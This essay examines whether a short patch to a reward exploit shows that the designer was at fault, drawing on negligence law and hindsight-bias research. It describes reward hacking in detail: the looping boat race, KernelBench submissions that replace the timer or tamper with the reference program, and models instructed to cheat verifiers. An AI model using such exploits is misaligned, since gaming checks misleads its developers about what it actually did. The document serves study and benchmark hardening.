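# What the ease of patching a reward exploit implies about designer fault

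## What is a reward exploit, and what does a patch to one look like?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The rule that produces the score is the reward function. Formally, it takes the agent's state, its action and the state that followed, and returns a number. Training pushes the agent towards the largest total of these numbers. People choose the reward function as a stand-in for something they want, such as a finished race or a working program.

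In many tasks, especially in programming, a program called a verifier runs the agent's work through a set of checks and gives a reward if the work passes. Developers use the same verifiers in benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, so a flaw in a verifier can distort both what a model learns and how good it appears to be.

A reward exploit is a way to earn a high reward without doing the task the designer intended. "Designer" here means any person, team or organisation that chose the reward, the verifier or the agent's environment. Researchers also use the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming". *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the latter as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of its examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red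 Lego block on a blue one, and its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm raised that face by flipping the red block over instead of stacking it.

A patch is a change that closes a discovered exploit. For the Lego task, the patched reward would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

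### The boat race

The best-known exploit comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing, so it included the game in an internal benchmark, according to its 2016 post *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei.

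The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could knock over three targets that kept reappearing. It turned in a large circle, timing each pass to hit the targets as they came back, while it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. OpenAI is the designer here because it chose to use the game's scoring rule as the reward, even though it did not write that rule.

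The post reports no patch. Clark and Amodei suggested broader remedies: imitating human players, asking people to rate the agent's runs, or inferring from many similar games that the goal of a race is to finish it. A short fix appeared a year later in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which rebuilt the problem on a small grid. The boat moves around a ring of eight cells, four of which carry arrows pointing clockwise. It loses 1 point for every move and gains 3 for entering an arrow cell in the arrow's direction. A full lap takes eight moves and crosses four arrows, so it scores 12 − 8 = 4 points. The boat can score the same 4 points without going around the ring, by spending eight moves stepping on and off a single arrow, because it still enters an arrow four times.

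Leike and colleagues gave the grid another score, hidden from the agent, equal to clockwise motion minus counter-clockwise motion. Stepping back and forth earns nothing on this score because the steps cancel. The patch is to use this net progress as the reward, which adds one term to the rule. It works, at least on the grid. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes ten agents that behaved well after training on net progress, and reports that an agent trained only on the arrow points discovers the exploit by itself.

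Whether an agent falls into the loop depends on the agent as well as the rule. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave several language models a text version of the grid without explaining the goal or the rewards. GPT-5-mini ended up moving back and forth between two cells, and continued even as it described the oscillation in its written reasoning. Under the same conditions, Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove laps.

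### The KernelBench timer

KernelBench is a benchmark in which language models write kernels, the small programs that do a neural network's arithmetic on a graphics processor. Each task supplies a reference program, and the model has to write a faster one that gives the same output. The verifier checks the submission's output, times it, and calculates the speedup by dividing the reference program's time by the submission's time.

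*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes how a submission can falsify its timing. The verifier reads the clock through an ordinary Python function, `time.perf_counter`, and Python allows code to replace such a function while a program is running, which is called monkey-patching. A submission can therefore swap in a function that always returns zero. The measured time is then zero, and the verifier reports an infinite speedup even though the kernel is no faster.

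Zhong and colleagues name two possible fixes. One adds an integrity check on the timing function. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a kernel benchmark from the chip maker NVIDIA, uses such a check. Its verifier compares the memory addresses of critical timing functions before and after the submission runs, and a changed address reveals the swap. The other fix moves the clock into a separate process, a running program with its own memory, which the submission cannot modify. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) protects both its timing and its accuracy checks this way.

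When Zhong and colleagues hardened KernelBench, though, isolating each trial in its own process interfered with honest kernels that set up their own connection to NVIDIA's matrix library instead of using the usual interface. They relaxed that defence and another overly strict one, and the remaining defences still stopped every attack in their test set.

The boat found behaviour that the scoring rule happened to reward, without changing the rule. The kernel submission altered the clock used to measure it, which Krakovna and colleagues treat as a separate problem called reward tampering. The designer of the boat's reward needed to ask what else the score would reward, while the designer of the kernel task needed to ask who could write to the clock.

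### Where a patch goes

Net progress in the boat race and the added conditions in the Lego task are patches to the reward, because they change what earns points. A patch to the verifier changes how the program checks the work but not the goal. The timer fixes are patches of this kind, and KernelBench has needed several others. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that the timing code measured only the main queue of work on the graphics processor, so a kernel that sent its work to another queue seemed to finish almost at once. Of 250 generated programs, 82 did this. The patch waits for all queues to empty before it reads the end time. *Kevin* (2025) reports that the verifier ran the reference program immediately before the submission, which then received the same piece of memory with the right answer still in it. A kernel that computed only part of the answer could pass. The patch runs the submission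 first.

Designers can also patch the environment, meaning the tasks, files and permissions the agent works with. Some KernelBench tasks contained a step that turned every input into a row of ones, so a program could in principle pass by returning ones without computing anything. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how the benchmark's maintainers rewrote such tasks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites the Qwen Team, which restricted permissions by blocking certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub. Its agents then tried to get around the block with other commands.

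A designer can often close the same exploit in more than one of these places. OpenAI could in principle have changed the environment by stopping the lagoon's targets from reappearing, without changing the scoring rule. That might have been harder or easier than adding a term to the reward, depending on how much of the game's code the company could edit. The length of a fix therefore depends on what the designer controls as well as on the flaw.

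### What fault requires

Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to the task specification rather than the learning algorithm. But the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the AI as the main cause of the boat race incident and classifies the outcome as unintentional. Neither classification settles whether the designer was at fault, since a designer can cause a failure that no reasonable designer would have prevented.

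A designer is at fault for an exploit when three conditions hold:

1. The flaw was foreseeable: a competent designer could have discovered it beforehand at reasonable cost.
2. A precaution against it was affordable.
3. The designer did not take that precaution.

All three conditions depend on what the designer could have known at the time. An easy fix doesn't directly show whether the flaw was foreseeable, because a one-line repair can fix a flaw that any programmer would notice in a minute or one that nobody notices for a year. It doesn't help with the third condition either, where the evidence is the project's history of what the team checked and what it left unchecked.

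An easy fix is only partial evidence that a precaution was practical, because the designer also has to find the flaw and live with the change afterwards. The number of lines in a patch measures only the work of writing it. It leaves out the honest kernels that process isolation broke, and restrictions like the one Lin and colleagues accepted when they banned multiple work queues altogether. They judged that the heavy kernels they cared about would lose little from the ban, but that was a judgement about their users.

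The eventual patch is also only one of the precautions a designer might have taken. Stanford Scaling Intelligence recommends comparing every reported time with the physical limit of the hardware. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and an Nvidia H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion per second at the relevant precision, so a kernel that performs them all needs at least about 0.138 milliseconds. This check would catch a measured time of zero even if the designer had never heard of monkey-patching. A designer could therefore be at fault for a flaw that takes long and difficult work to repair properly, if a simple check would have caught it.

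### Two readings of an easy fix

When a patch is only one line, it can seem that the designer should have included that line from the start. The best case for this reading is that the line is short and usually states something the designer already knew. Anyone who wants a boat to finish a race knows that moving backwards is not progress, and that a contestant should not hold the stopwatch. If writing that knowledge down takes a minute, even a slight suspicion of trouble is reason enough to do it.

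The boat race adds a historical argument, because that kind of flaw was already on record. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides dated 24 November 2016, quotes a 1998 experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, already referred to well-known "bugs" of this sort, and they proved a remedy. The designer assigns each state *s* a potential Φ(*s*), a number that can express how close the state is to the goal, and pays the agent a bonus of

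F(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

for moving from *s* to *s*′ by action *a*, where γ is the discount on future rewards. With no discount (γ = 1), the bonuses around any loop add up to zero, so circling gains nothing, and the best behaviour under the original reward stays the best. Klassen's slides illustrate the bug with a small diagram in which each step costs 1, each step in the right direction earns 3 extra, and riding in a circle beats reaching the goal. OpenAI published its post 27 days after the date on those slides, and the post itself refers readers to an earlier paper of the company's on the same general issue. The match is not perfect. The theorem concerns bonuses that a designer adds to a reward which is already correct, whereas OpenAI took over a game's score whole and had no correct reward to add to. Still, a reader of the 1999 paper had good reason to ask whether the boat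 could profit from going round in circles.

On one reading, a short patch is misleading because the fix was one line only after someone knew where to look. Before the exploit was discovered, the designer faced a very large number of lines that might be needed. Each was easy to add, but nearly all were unnecessary, and nothing indicated which one mattered. Leike and colleagues hold that hardly anyone can write a reward without mistakes for a real-world task of any complexity. Krakovna and colleagues add that the false assumptions behind exploits are seldom explicit, and are more likely "details that simply never occurred to the designer". A designer cannot weigh the effort of a precaution against a danger they have not thought of.

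Testing does not reliably alert a designer to the danger either. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a strong learning algorithm may find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss, so a designer can test a reward on last year's agent, see nothing wrong, and meet the exploit only with this year's. `time.perf_counter` is likewise a sensible way to time a program whose author isn't trying to cheat the timer. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk that opens with the boat race, Laidlaw (2025) remarks that people know reward hacking when they see it, after they have optimised an objective that "seemed reasonable". It is easy to recognise once the boat is already circling. Getting to that point can take a lot of work even when no agent is cheating. Arellano, writing for the company Wafer about a blind spot in a kernel benchmark, reports a three-line fix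 that followed an investigation of 27 experiments.

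## Does a short fix show that the flaw was easy to find?

A short fix shows that a flaw was easy to close once someone had found it. To close it in advance, the designer would have had to find it first, which can take far longer than writing the fix. The precaution the designer left out was therefore the search that would have revealed which line to write. Taking that precaution would have required the effort of finding the flaw before anyone exploited it, as well as the effort of closing it.

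### The search is part of the precaution

The best-known test in the economic analysis of negligence is the Hand formula, which the American judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). As *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* explains it, a person breaches her duty of care if she leaves out a measure that would have cost less than the expected harm. In symbols, she owes the precaution when

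B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss.

The precaution at issue in *Carroll Towing* was having someone on board a barge to notice trouble. The barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge's bottom. Judge Hand wrote that two tugs came to help with pumps on board, and could have kept the barge afloat had their crews known about the leak. Nobody saw it because the barge's attendant had gone ashore the evening before. Pumping would have taken little effort, but Hand weighed the risk against the burden of keeping an attendant on board during working hours.

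In a negligence case, the plaintiff chooses which precaution to argue the defendant should have taken. The plaintiff must then show that the precaution would have prevented the injury and that it was reasonable to require it, according to the legal scholar Bruce Chapman, whom Guttel quotes in *The (Hidden) Risk of Opportunistic Precautions* (2007). Mark Grady's article "Untaken Precautions" (1989) made the plaintiff's choice central to its account of how courts decide these cases. The plaintiff chooses after the accident, when they can see what would have worked, and has good reason to pick the cheapest precaution that would have. A critic would have the same reason even without hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more predictable after learning that it happened.

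For a reward exploit, the precaution that appears to take the least effort is usually the patch. It passes Chapman's first test, since the exploit would have failed if the patch had been in place. It also seems to pass the second, because a line of code takes almost no effort to write. But the designer would have had to know which exploit was coming to choose that line. A fair critic has to name a precaution that the designer could have chosen without that knowledge, such as reading through the verifier or hiring someone to attack it, and then count the time and money it would have taken.

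Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Causation and Forseeability*, draws a related distinction between two senses of cause. An act is a cause in the backward-looking sense if the harm would not have happened without it, and in the forward-looking sense if it made the harm more likely. In an American case of 1899, a speeding streetcar reached a spot just as a tree fell there. The speeding was a cause only in the backward-looking sense, because a slower streetcar would have escaped but speeding does not raise the chance of being under a falling tree. "One more line would have stopped it" is also a backward-looking claim. It is true of every exploit with a one-line patch, including those that no reasonable search would have found. Whether the designer was at fault depends on how risky it was, at the time, not to look.

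### Paying to find out about a risk

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, analysed the decision to look as a choice of its own. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, extend that analysis and set out the basic model. Someone is about to do something that may be safe or dangerous, and does not know which. They can stay ignorant and take a middling amount of care, or find out and fit their care to the danger. In slightly simplified notation, the saving to society from finding out is

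V = C₀ − (p₁C₁ + p₂C₂)

Here C₀ is the lowest expected cost, counting both care and accidents, that a person can achieve without knowing whether the activity is safe or dangerous. C₁ and C₂ are the lowest costs after learning that it is safe or dangerous, respectively, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of those two cases. Bajtelsmit and Thistle treat information as free. If it costs *k*, finding out is worthwhile only when V is greater than *k*.

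In that comparison, a short fix raises V but does not change *k*. V rises because a designer who knows about the flaw can remove it easily, which makes C₂ small. An easy fix is therefore a reason to search harder than for a flaw that would be impractical to repair, but it does not show how difficult the search would be.

Shavell also compared versions of the negligence rule. Some judge both the decision to become informed and the care taken afterwards, while others judge only the care. Rules that require or assume a reasonable effort to find out lead people to gather the right amount of information. Others can lead them to gather too much or too little. A critic who asks only whether the line was in the code is applying a rule about care alone. Bajtelsmit and Thistle, drawing on Louis Kaplow, add that information has value only if it arrives before the decision it bears on. A designer learns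 from an exploit in the wild exactly which line to write, without having to search for it, but too late for the release that was exploited.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a verifier has 200 places where a flaw might be, and each takes two hours to check. If the designer releases it unchecked, there is a 0.3 chance that an agent will exploit a flaw and spoil 500 hours of work. Fixing the flaw would take ten minutes. A second designer has the same verifier and faces the same risk, but has a checklist of flaws earlier designers ran into, which narrows the search to ten places.

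| | No checklist | With a checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Places to check | 200 | 10 |
| Search cost | 400 hours | 20 hours |
| Patch cost | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Expected loss (0.3 × 500) | 150 hours | 150 hours |
| Does the designer owe the search? | No | Yes |

The fix and the harm are the same in both columns. A critic who counted only the patch would compare the ten-minute fix with the 150 hours of harm and find both designers at fault. In the model, V is almost the whole 150 hours, because a designer who knew about the flaw could remove it in ten minutes. The first designer would need 400 hours to find the flaw, while the second would need only 20.

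The first designer could object to doing even part of the search. If the flaw is equally likely to be in any of the 200 places, each check takes two hours and removes only 0.75 hours of expected loss. Stopping as soon as the flaw turns up does not make the full search worthwhile either. Assuming there is at most one flaw, and that an agent will exploit it if it exists, the average search time falls only from 400 hours to about 340. The second designer's checklist would justify the work even if it were much worse. If it had only a 15 percent chance of including the right place, checking all ten places would still save 22.5 expected hours for about 20 hours' work.

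The answer also depends on who bears the loss. *Tort Law as a Public Good* (Hemel, 2016) points out that an industry of rational firms may fail to adopt a worthwhile precaution because no single firm gains enough to pay for finding out that it is worthwhile. If ten teams train on the verifier in the example and each has an expected loss of 150 hours, their joint expected loss is 1,500 hours, far more than the 400 hours the search would take. A team that considered only its own loss would still decline to search. The maintainer of a widely used benchmark therefore has a duty to search more than someone who writes a verifier for one experiment, even if the code is identical.

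A serious objection to the example is that the first designer might not need to search at all. Adding a ten-minute guard in all 200 places would take about 33 hours, well under 150. This works if the designer can write each guard without first studying the place it protects, and if the guards do not block honest work. Often the designer spends the two hours of checking working out what the guard should be. But some precautions cover many places at once, such as running the verifier where the agent cannot touch it. When such a precaution is available, the designer is obliged to take it, and how long the particular flaw would take to find hardly matters.

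A careless designer may still not be to blame for a particular exploit. Ben-Shahar repeats an example from the legal scholar Marcel Kahan, in which a stadium owner should build a ten-foot fence but builds a nine-foot one. The owner's negligence causes only the accidents from balls that pass between nine and ten feet up, because higher balls would have cleared a proper fence too. Likewise, if the second designer skips the checklist and an agent exploits one of the 190 places the checklist left out, following it would not have helped.

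### A short fix as evidence

Someone judging an exploit from outside rarely knows how much work it would have taken to find the flaw beforehand. They may know only that the fix was short, and want to treat that as evidence that the flaw was foreseeable. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more common short fixes are among foreseeable flaws than among unforeseeable ones.

Suppose that 95 percent of foreseeable flaws have short fixes, and 90 percent of unforeseeable ones do too. These figures are also invented. A judge who starts with even odds, and then learns that the fix was short, should put the probability that the flaw was foreseeable at

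0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

Learning that the fix was short raises the judge's estimate of the probability that the flaw was foreseeable from 50 percent to 51. On the same figures, a long fix would change the estimate more. Only 5 percent of foreseeable flaws have a long fix, against 10 percent of unforeseeable flaws, so the probability would fall to 33 percent.

Nobody appears to have measured the real rates, and the conclusion would change if they were far apart. If only 30 percent of unforeseeable flaws had short fixes, a short fix would raise the probability that the flaw was foreseeable to 76 percent. There is some reason to expect the two rates to be close. A patch only has to block a route that an attacker has already mapped, and one added condition will often block an obscure route as well as an obvious one. The developer can also stop once the known exploit fails, which keeps the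 fix short even if the underlying weakness is large.

Better evidence would come from people or programs that searched for flaws without knowing about this one. If most of them found it quickly, it was foreseeable, however long the patch was.

### What a hint is worth to an attacker

AI models that attack verifiers on request provide some evidence of this kind. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told three models to earn the reward on 102 tasks without doing them. The tasks came from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line jobs for AI agents. Each model had three attempts at each task under each condition.

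In one condition the attacker received the task, its working environment and the instruction to cheat. In another it also received descriptions of eight known exploits, taken from two public reports. One exploit replaces the Python interpreter with a program that writes a passing reward when the verifier calls it. Each description explained the exploit's mechanism and the assumption it broke, but the attacker still had to build an exploit that worked on its own task. In a third condition the attacker had no descriptions but could read the verifier's source code. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the three attackers, also served as the judge and had to confirm that each success, including its own, was really an exploit. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded before anyone strengthened the tasks.

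| Attacker | No help | Known exploits described | Verifier's code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | 88.2% | 82.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 23.2% | 83.3% |

The descriptions doubled Sol's success rate. Without them, Sol failed all three attempts on 31 percent of the tasks; with them, it did so on 1 percent. On nearly a third of the tasks, a strong attacker that found nothing in three attempts could have succeeded after reading a few paragraphs. Gemini's success rate per attempt did not change, although it succeeded at least once on more tasks (46 percent with the descriptions, 37 percent without). It may have understood the descriptions but been unable to build what they described. Its large gain from seeing the code suggests that it needed information about where the particular verifier was weak.

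Hints do not always help, and they help little when an attacker can already find an easy exploit. On KernelBench, the benchmark of GPU programs in which a submission could replace the clock, Zeng and colleagues found that descriptions of known exploits lowered Opus 5's success from 93.1 to 67.9 percent and Gemini's from 50.9 to 27.7, while Sol's hardly changed. On SETA, a large set of automatically generated command-line tasks, the descriptions lowered only Gemini's success. Zhong and colleagues had earlier seen the same pattern on KernelBench with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which succeeded in 62 percent of attempts with a hint and 76 percent without. In their experiment, each attacker given a hint had to carry out one assigned strategy, good or bad, while the others could use whatever worked. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the attackers tested by Zeng and colleagues could choose among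 the descriptions or ignore them. Perhaps the descriptions drew them away from simpler exploits they would have found alone.

The gains are also small compared with the worked example, where knowing the answer saved 400 hours. If Sol's attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, it would need 2.3 of them on average without the descriptions and 1.1 with them. But the comparison leaves out the effort of coming to suspect that there is anything to find, because even the attackers without descriptions had been told to look for a way to cheat. A programmer writing a timer has no such instruction and is thinking about whether it measures time correctly.

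One KernelBench exploit was much harder to find. Most cheating submissions try to shrink their own measured time, but in a task on 3D average pooling, an attacker working for Zhong and colleagues inflated the reference program's time. Its submission searched Python's memory for the reference program and altered it to perform useless matrix multiplications before every timed run. The verifier reported a speedup of 93,862 times. None of 49 attempts by attackers who could not see the verifier's code used this method, while attackers who could see the code succeeded with the method twice. Running the two programs in separate processes blocks the exploit, and this fix is easy to state in a sentence.

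Zero successes in 49 attempts is compatible with a chance of up to about 6 percent per attempt, so the exploit was rare but perhaps not impossible to find. The attempts may also make it look more obscure than it was. On another task with the same type of verifier, 76 percent of Gemini's unaided attacks succeeded by some method, and an attacker that finds an easy exploit has no reason to keep looking for a less obvious one.

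### Why an AI attacker is an imperfect stand-in for a designer

The designer wrote the verifier, or can at least read it, so the closer comparison is the column for attackers who could see the code. An attacker without the code faces a harder search than the designer did. With the code, all three models succeeded in more than four out of five attempts, which counts against designers.

Other differences are reasons to blame the designer less. The attackers were 2026 models, and some may have been trained on published accounts of these exploits, which a person building the benchmark earlier could not have read. They also only had to attack, while a designer has to make the task solvable, the tests correct and the benchmark run on other people's machines.

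People and models also miss different flaws. Zhong and colleagues note that their collections of known exploits include some that people found through "creative leaps" the agents currently miss. They expect models of the same generation to think of similar attacks, because those models learned from similar data. A flaw that fifty copies of one model overlook might be obvious to a person with a background in computer security, so many failed attempts by one model are weaker evidence that the flaw was hard to find than the same number of failures by different people.

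Models have made it cheaper to search for flaws. Zeng and colleagues estimate that their automated procedure, in which the same model attacks a verifier and then repairs it, cost $1.45 per task on Terminal Bench and $4.42 on KernelBench in model fees. Those figures cover both search and repair but exclude preparation and some model calls, and the procedure missed some flaws. The total for 105 Terminal Bench tasks was about $153, less than many programmers charge for two hours. A designer who released an unexamined verifier in 2024 could argue that a thorough search was too expensive. That argument is much weaker for a similar verifier released at the end of 2026, even if the flaw and the fix are the same.

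### Small flaws that lasted

Security engineers have long known that a flaw can go unnoticed for a long time and still need only a tiny fix. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free encryption library that a large share of web servers used. One OpenSSL feature let a computer send a short message, state its length, and ask the server to repeat it. The server did not check the stated length. An attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. OpenSSL released the flawed code in March 2012, and the public learned of the flaw in April 2014. The fix added a few lines that compare the stated length with the real one. Anyone could have read the code during those two years, and a second developer had reviewed it before OpenSSL accepted it.

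Apple's "goto fail" flaw was even smaller. In the code that checks whether a secure website is genuine, the instruction `goto fail;` appeared twice in a row. The first copy ran only if an earlier step had failed, but the second ran every time and skipped the final check, so an impostor's site could pass. The flaw reached iPhones in September 2012, and Apple removed the extra line in February 2014.

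These cases show that a flaw with a one-line fix can go unfixed for a long time, but the delay alone doesn't show how hard the flaw was to find. A flaw can survive because it is hard to find or because few people look. In Apple's "goto fail" bug, a duplicated line prevented the code immediately after it from running. Some compilers warn about such code if a programmer turns that warning on, and with it on, finding the flaw would have taken a few minutes. Heartbleed gave no such signal, because the code worked as intended whenever the sender gave accurate information. The two repairs were about equally easy, but the case for fault is stronger against Apple because its flaw was easier to find.

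OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a closer parallel, from training itself. The company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. One training reward was meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, but the company had "unknowingly" set it up to favour answers with creatures in them. Rogero counts this as reward hacking. The creatures raised the score without making the answers fit the intended personality any better.

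OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in a check of verbal habits. Use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent. That did not look alarming at the time, and the company found the cause only after GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures became even more frequent. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins. Staff then compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that did not, and one reward "stood out immediately". It favoured outputs with those words in 76.2 percent of the datasets they examined.

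The decisive comparison was simple, but only once someone knew to look for the word "goblin". Before that, the designer would have had to check which of many thousands of words and phrases each reward favoured. Removing the reward was also simple, but it came too late to be enough. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and examples full of creatures had entered its training data. OpenAI had to filter such examples out of later training data and add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the habit. The company says the investigation produced new tools for auditing its models' behaviour, which should make a similar flaw easier to find and harder to excuse.

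### Would a short test run have been enough?

One could reply that the designer didn't need to check 200 places by hand, and could have run an agent for an afternoon and looked at what it did. Training pushes an agent towards whatever scores well, so the agent does the searching and the designer only has to watch. Anyone watching a single race would have noticed OpenAI's racing boat going round in circles while on fire. Zeng and colleagues found that Opus 5, without any hints, broke 87.3 percent of the Terminal Bench tasks within three attempts. On KernelBench, Sol broke all 53 tasks they tested.

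This reply is largely right, and it limits what a designer can claim on the basis of the effort a search takes. The burden in the Hand formula should be that of the least demanding search with a reasonable chance of success, which may take far less effort than an exhaustive one. In the worked example, suppose a test run takes five hours and has an even chance of exposing the flaw. It would save 75 expected hours, so the first designer has a duty to do it, though not to do the 400-hour search. A designer can also decide on the test run without any idea of which exploit will turn up, which is not true of the critic's one-line patch.

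Testing for exploits depends on having an agent good enough to find them, and the designers of 2024 could not run Opus 5. Even with a strong agent, the tester has to recognise the exploit. A burning boat or an infinite speedup immediately looks absurd. The goblins were harder to recognise as a problem because a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming, as OpenAI puts it. Someone who read a few dozen answers from the Nerdy personality before its release would probably have found them suitably playful and had no reason to count the mentions of creatures.

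## How do people and courts judge a fix made after the harm?

Someone who judges a designer after an exploit already knows what the designer would have had to discover. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how such knowledge affects judgement. Courts have faced a version of the problem for longer, because people who cause an accident often repair what led to it, and the injured person then wants to use the repair as proof of carelessness.

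### Knowing how things turned out

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) reports experiments in which students in Israel read short descriptions of unfamiliar events. One passage described a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The students estimated the probability of four outcomes, including a British victory and a Gurkha victory. Some students read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the true one. For three of those groups, the stated outcome was false.

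English-speaking students who read only the passage gave a British victory a 33.8 percent chance on average, while those who also read that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. For a Gurkha victory, the average estimate was 21.3 percent among students who read only the passage and 38.4 percent among those told the Gurkhas had won. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability for every event and outcome studied, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

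The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. Hebrew-speaking students rated the relevance of a sentence in the passage saying that the British officers learned caution only after serious setbacks. On a seven-point scale, those who read that the British had won gave it 5.78, while those who read no outcome gave it 4.28. Hearing about the exploit probably has a similar effect on people who then read the KernelBench verifier. The line that reads the clock now seems hard to miss, though it used to look like any other line.

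Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. This made little difference, and the reported outcome still gained 9.2 points. In a further experiment, students guessed the answers of people who did not know the outcome, and the gain was 8.7 points. That task is the closest of the three to judging a designer, because the critic also has to work out what somebody else could have seen.

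FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat these experiments. Two failed, including a preregistered study from 2025. The successful one, from 2021, had 890 participants and repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome. The size of Fischhoff's original effect is therefore uncertain, and the case for hindsight bias depends more on the range of other studies that have found it. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) cite studies of surgeons, nurses and voters, among others, and report their own experiment on negligence.

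### The bridge at Duluth

Kamin and Rachlinski played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording, with slides, about a drawbridge in Duluth. The city had to decide whether to pay an operator to watch the river in winter, when the bridge was not in use, and raise the bridge if a flood threatened. The operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage. Under the Hand formula, the city therefore had a duty to hire the operator if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 percent.

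Some students acted as members of a city planning committee deciding whether to hire a bridge operator. Others acted as jurors in a case where the city had decided against hiring one. In the first winter after that decision, a barge and ice lodged under the bridge, and the river flooded a bakery. Both groups heard practically identical testimony, and the judge told the jurors to go by the information available when the city made its decision. Only 6 of the 25 committee members (24 percent) would have hired the operator, but 15 of the 26 jurors (58 percent) held the city liable for not hiring one.

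These figures do not show which group judged the risk better. Kamin and Rachlinski allow that people may underestimate a danger before it occurs. If so, hindsight would partly correct the mistake. Here, though, the evidence suggests that the committee judged the risk better. A meteorologist testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, or 8.3 percent, and had never risen as high as the new bridge. A flood also required something to block the gap under the bridge. Unless ice could dam the river at ordinary levels, the yearly chance of a flood was below 10 percent, and most of the jurors overestimated it.

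The paper acknowledges that the jurors decided alone, without discussing the case, and that a trial may invite blame in a way that a committee meeting does not. A more important limit for reward exploits is that the committee already knew what the danger was and which precaution would remove it, so its members only had to judge how likely the danger was. The designer of a verifier often has not thought of the danger at all, so an experiment about probability leaves out much of what a critic gains from hindsight.

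### Knowing the solution

Patent law deals with the kind of hindsight that matters more here, which comes from knowing the solution as well as the outcome. An inventor can patent something only if it would not have been obvious, at the time, to a person with ordinary skill in the field, but whoever decides this has usually already seen the invention.

Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, tested how hindsight affects mock jurors. The jurors read about an inventor's problem and judged whether a solution would have been obvious. Those who did not know the inventor's solution were much more likely to say that a solution was not obvious than those who did. Mandel concluded that hindsight distorts patent decisions more than it distorts other legal judgements.

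It makes sense that learning a solution should have a stronger effect than learning an outcome. Learning that a river flooded makes the flood seem more likely, but the reader still has to estimate a probability. A reader who learns a solution only has to check that it works, and may mistake how easy it is to check for how easy it was to invent. A patch to a reward exploit can lead to the same mistake, because anyone can see within seconds that a submission should not be able to replace the clock.

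Patents are an imperfect comparison. An inventor knows there is a problem to solve, but the author of a timer may have no idea that anything is wrong, which suggests that hindsight bias could be even stronger for exploits. On the other hand, an invention has to be new, while some reward flaws were documented long before a designer repeated them. None of these experiments involved people judging the designer of an AI system, but one that did would be simple to set up. Researchers could show programmers the original KernelBench verifier, tell half of them about the replaced clock, and ask all of them how likely a competent designer would have been to notice the weakness.

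Judges were wary of hindsight in patent cases long before psychologists measured it. *Not So Obvious After All* (Lunney and Johnson, 2012) describes an American case of 1897 about an improvement to the sewing machine. The court admitted that the improvement now seemed "a very simple thing to do", but it upheld the patent because of a fact that hindsight could not change, which was that the manufacturers' many skilled mechanics had failed to think of it in 20 years. They had a reason to look, since the improvement was valuable enough for one company to use in more than nine million machines.

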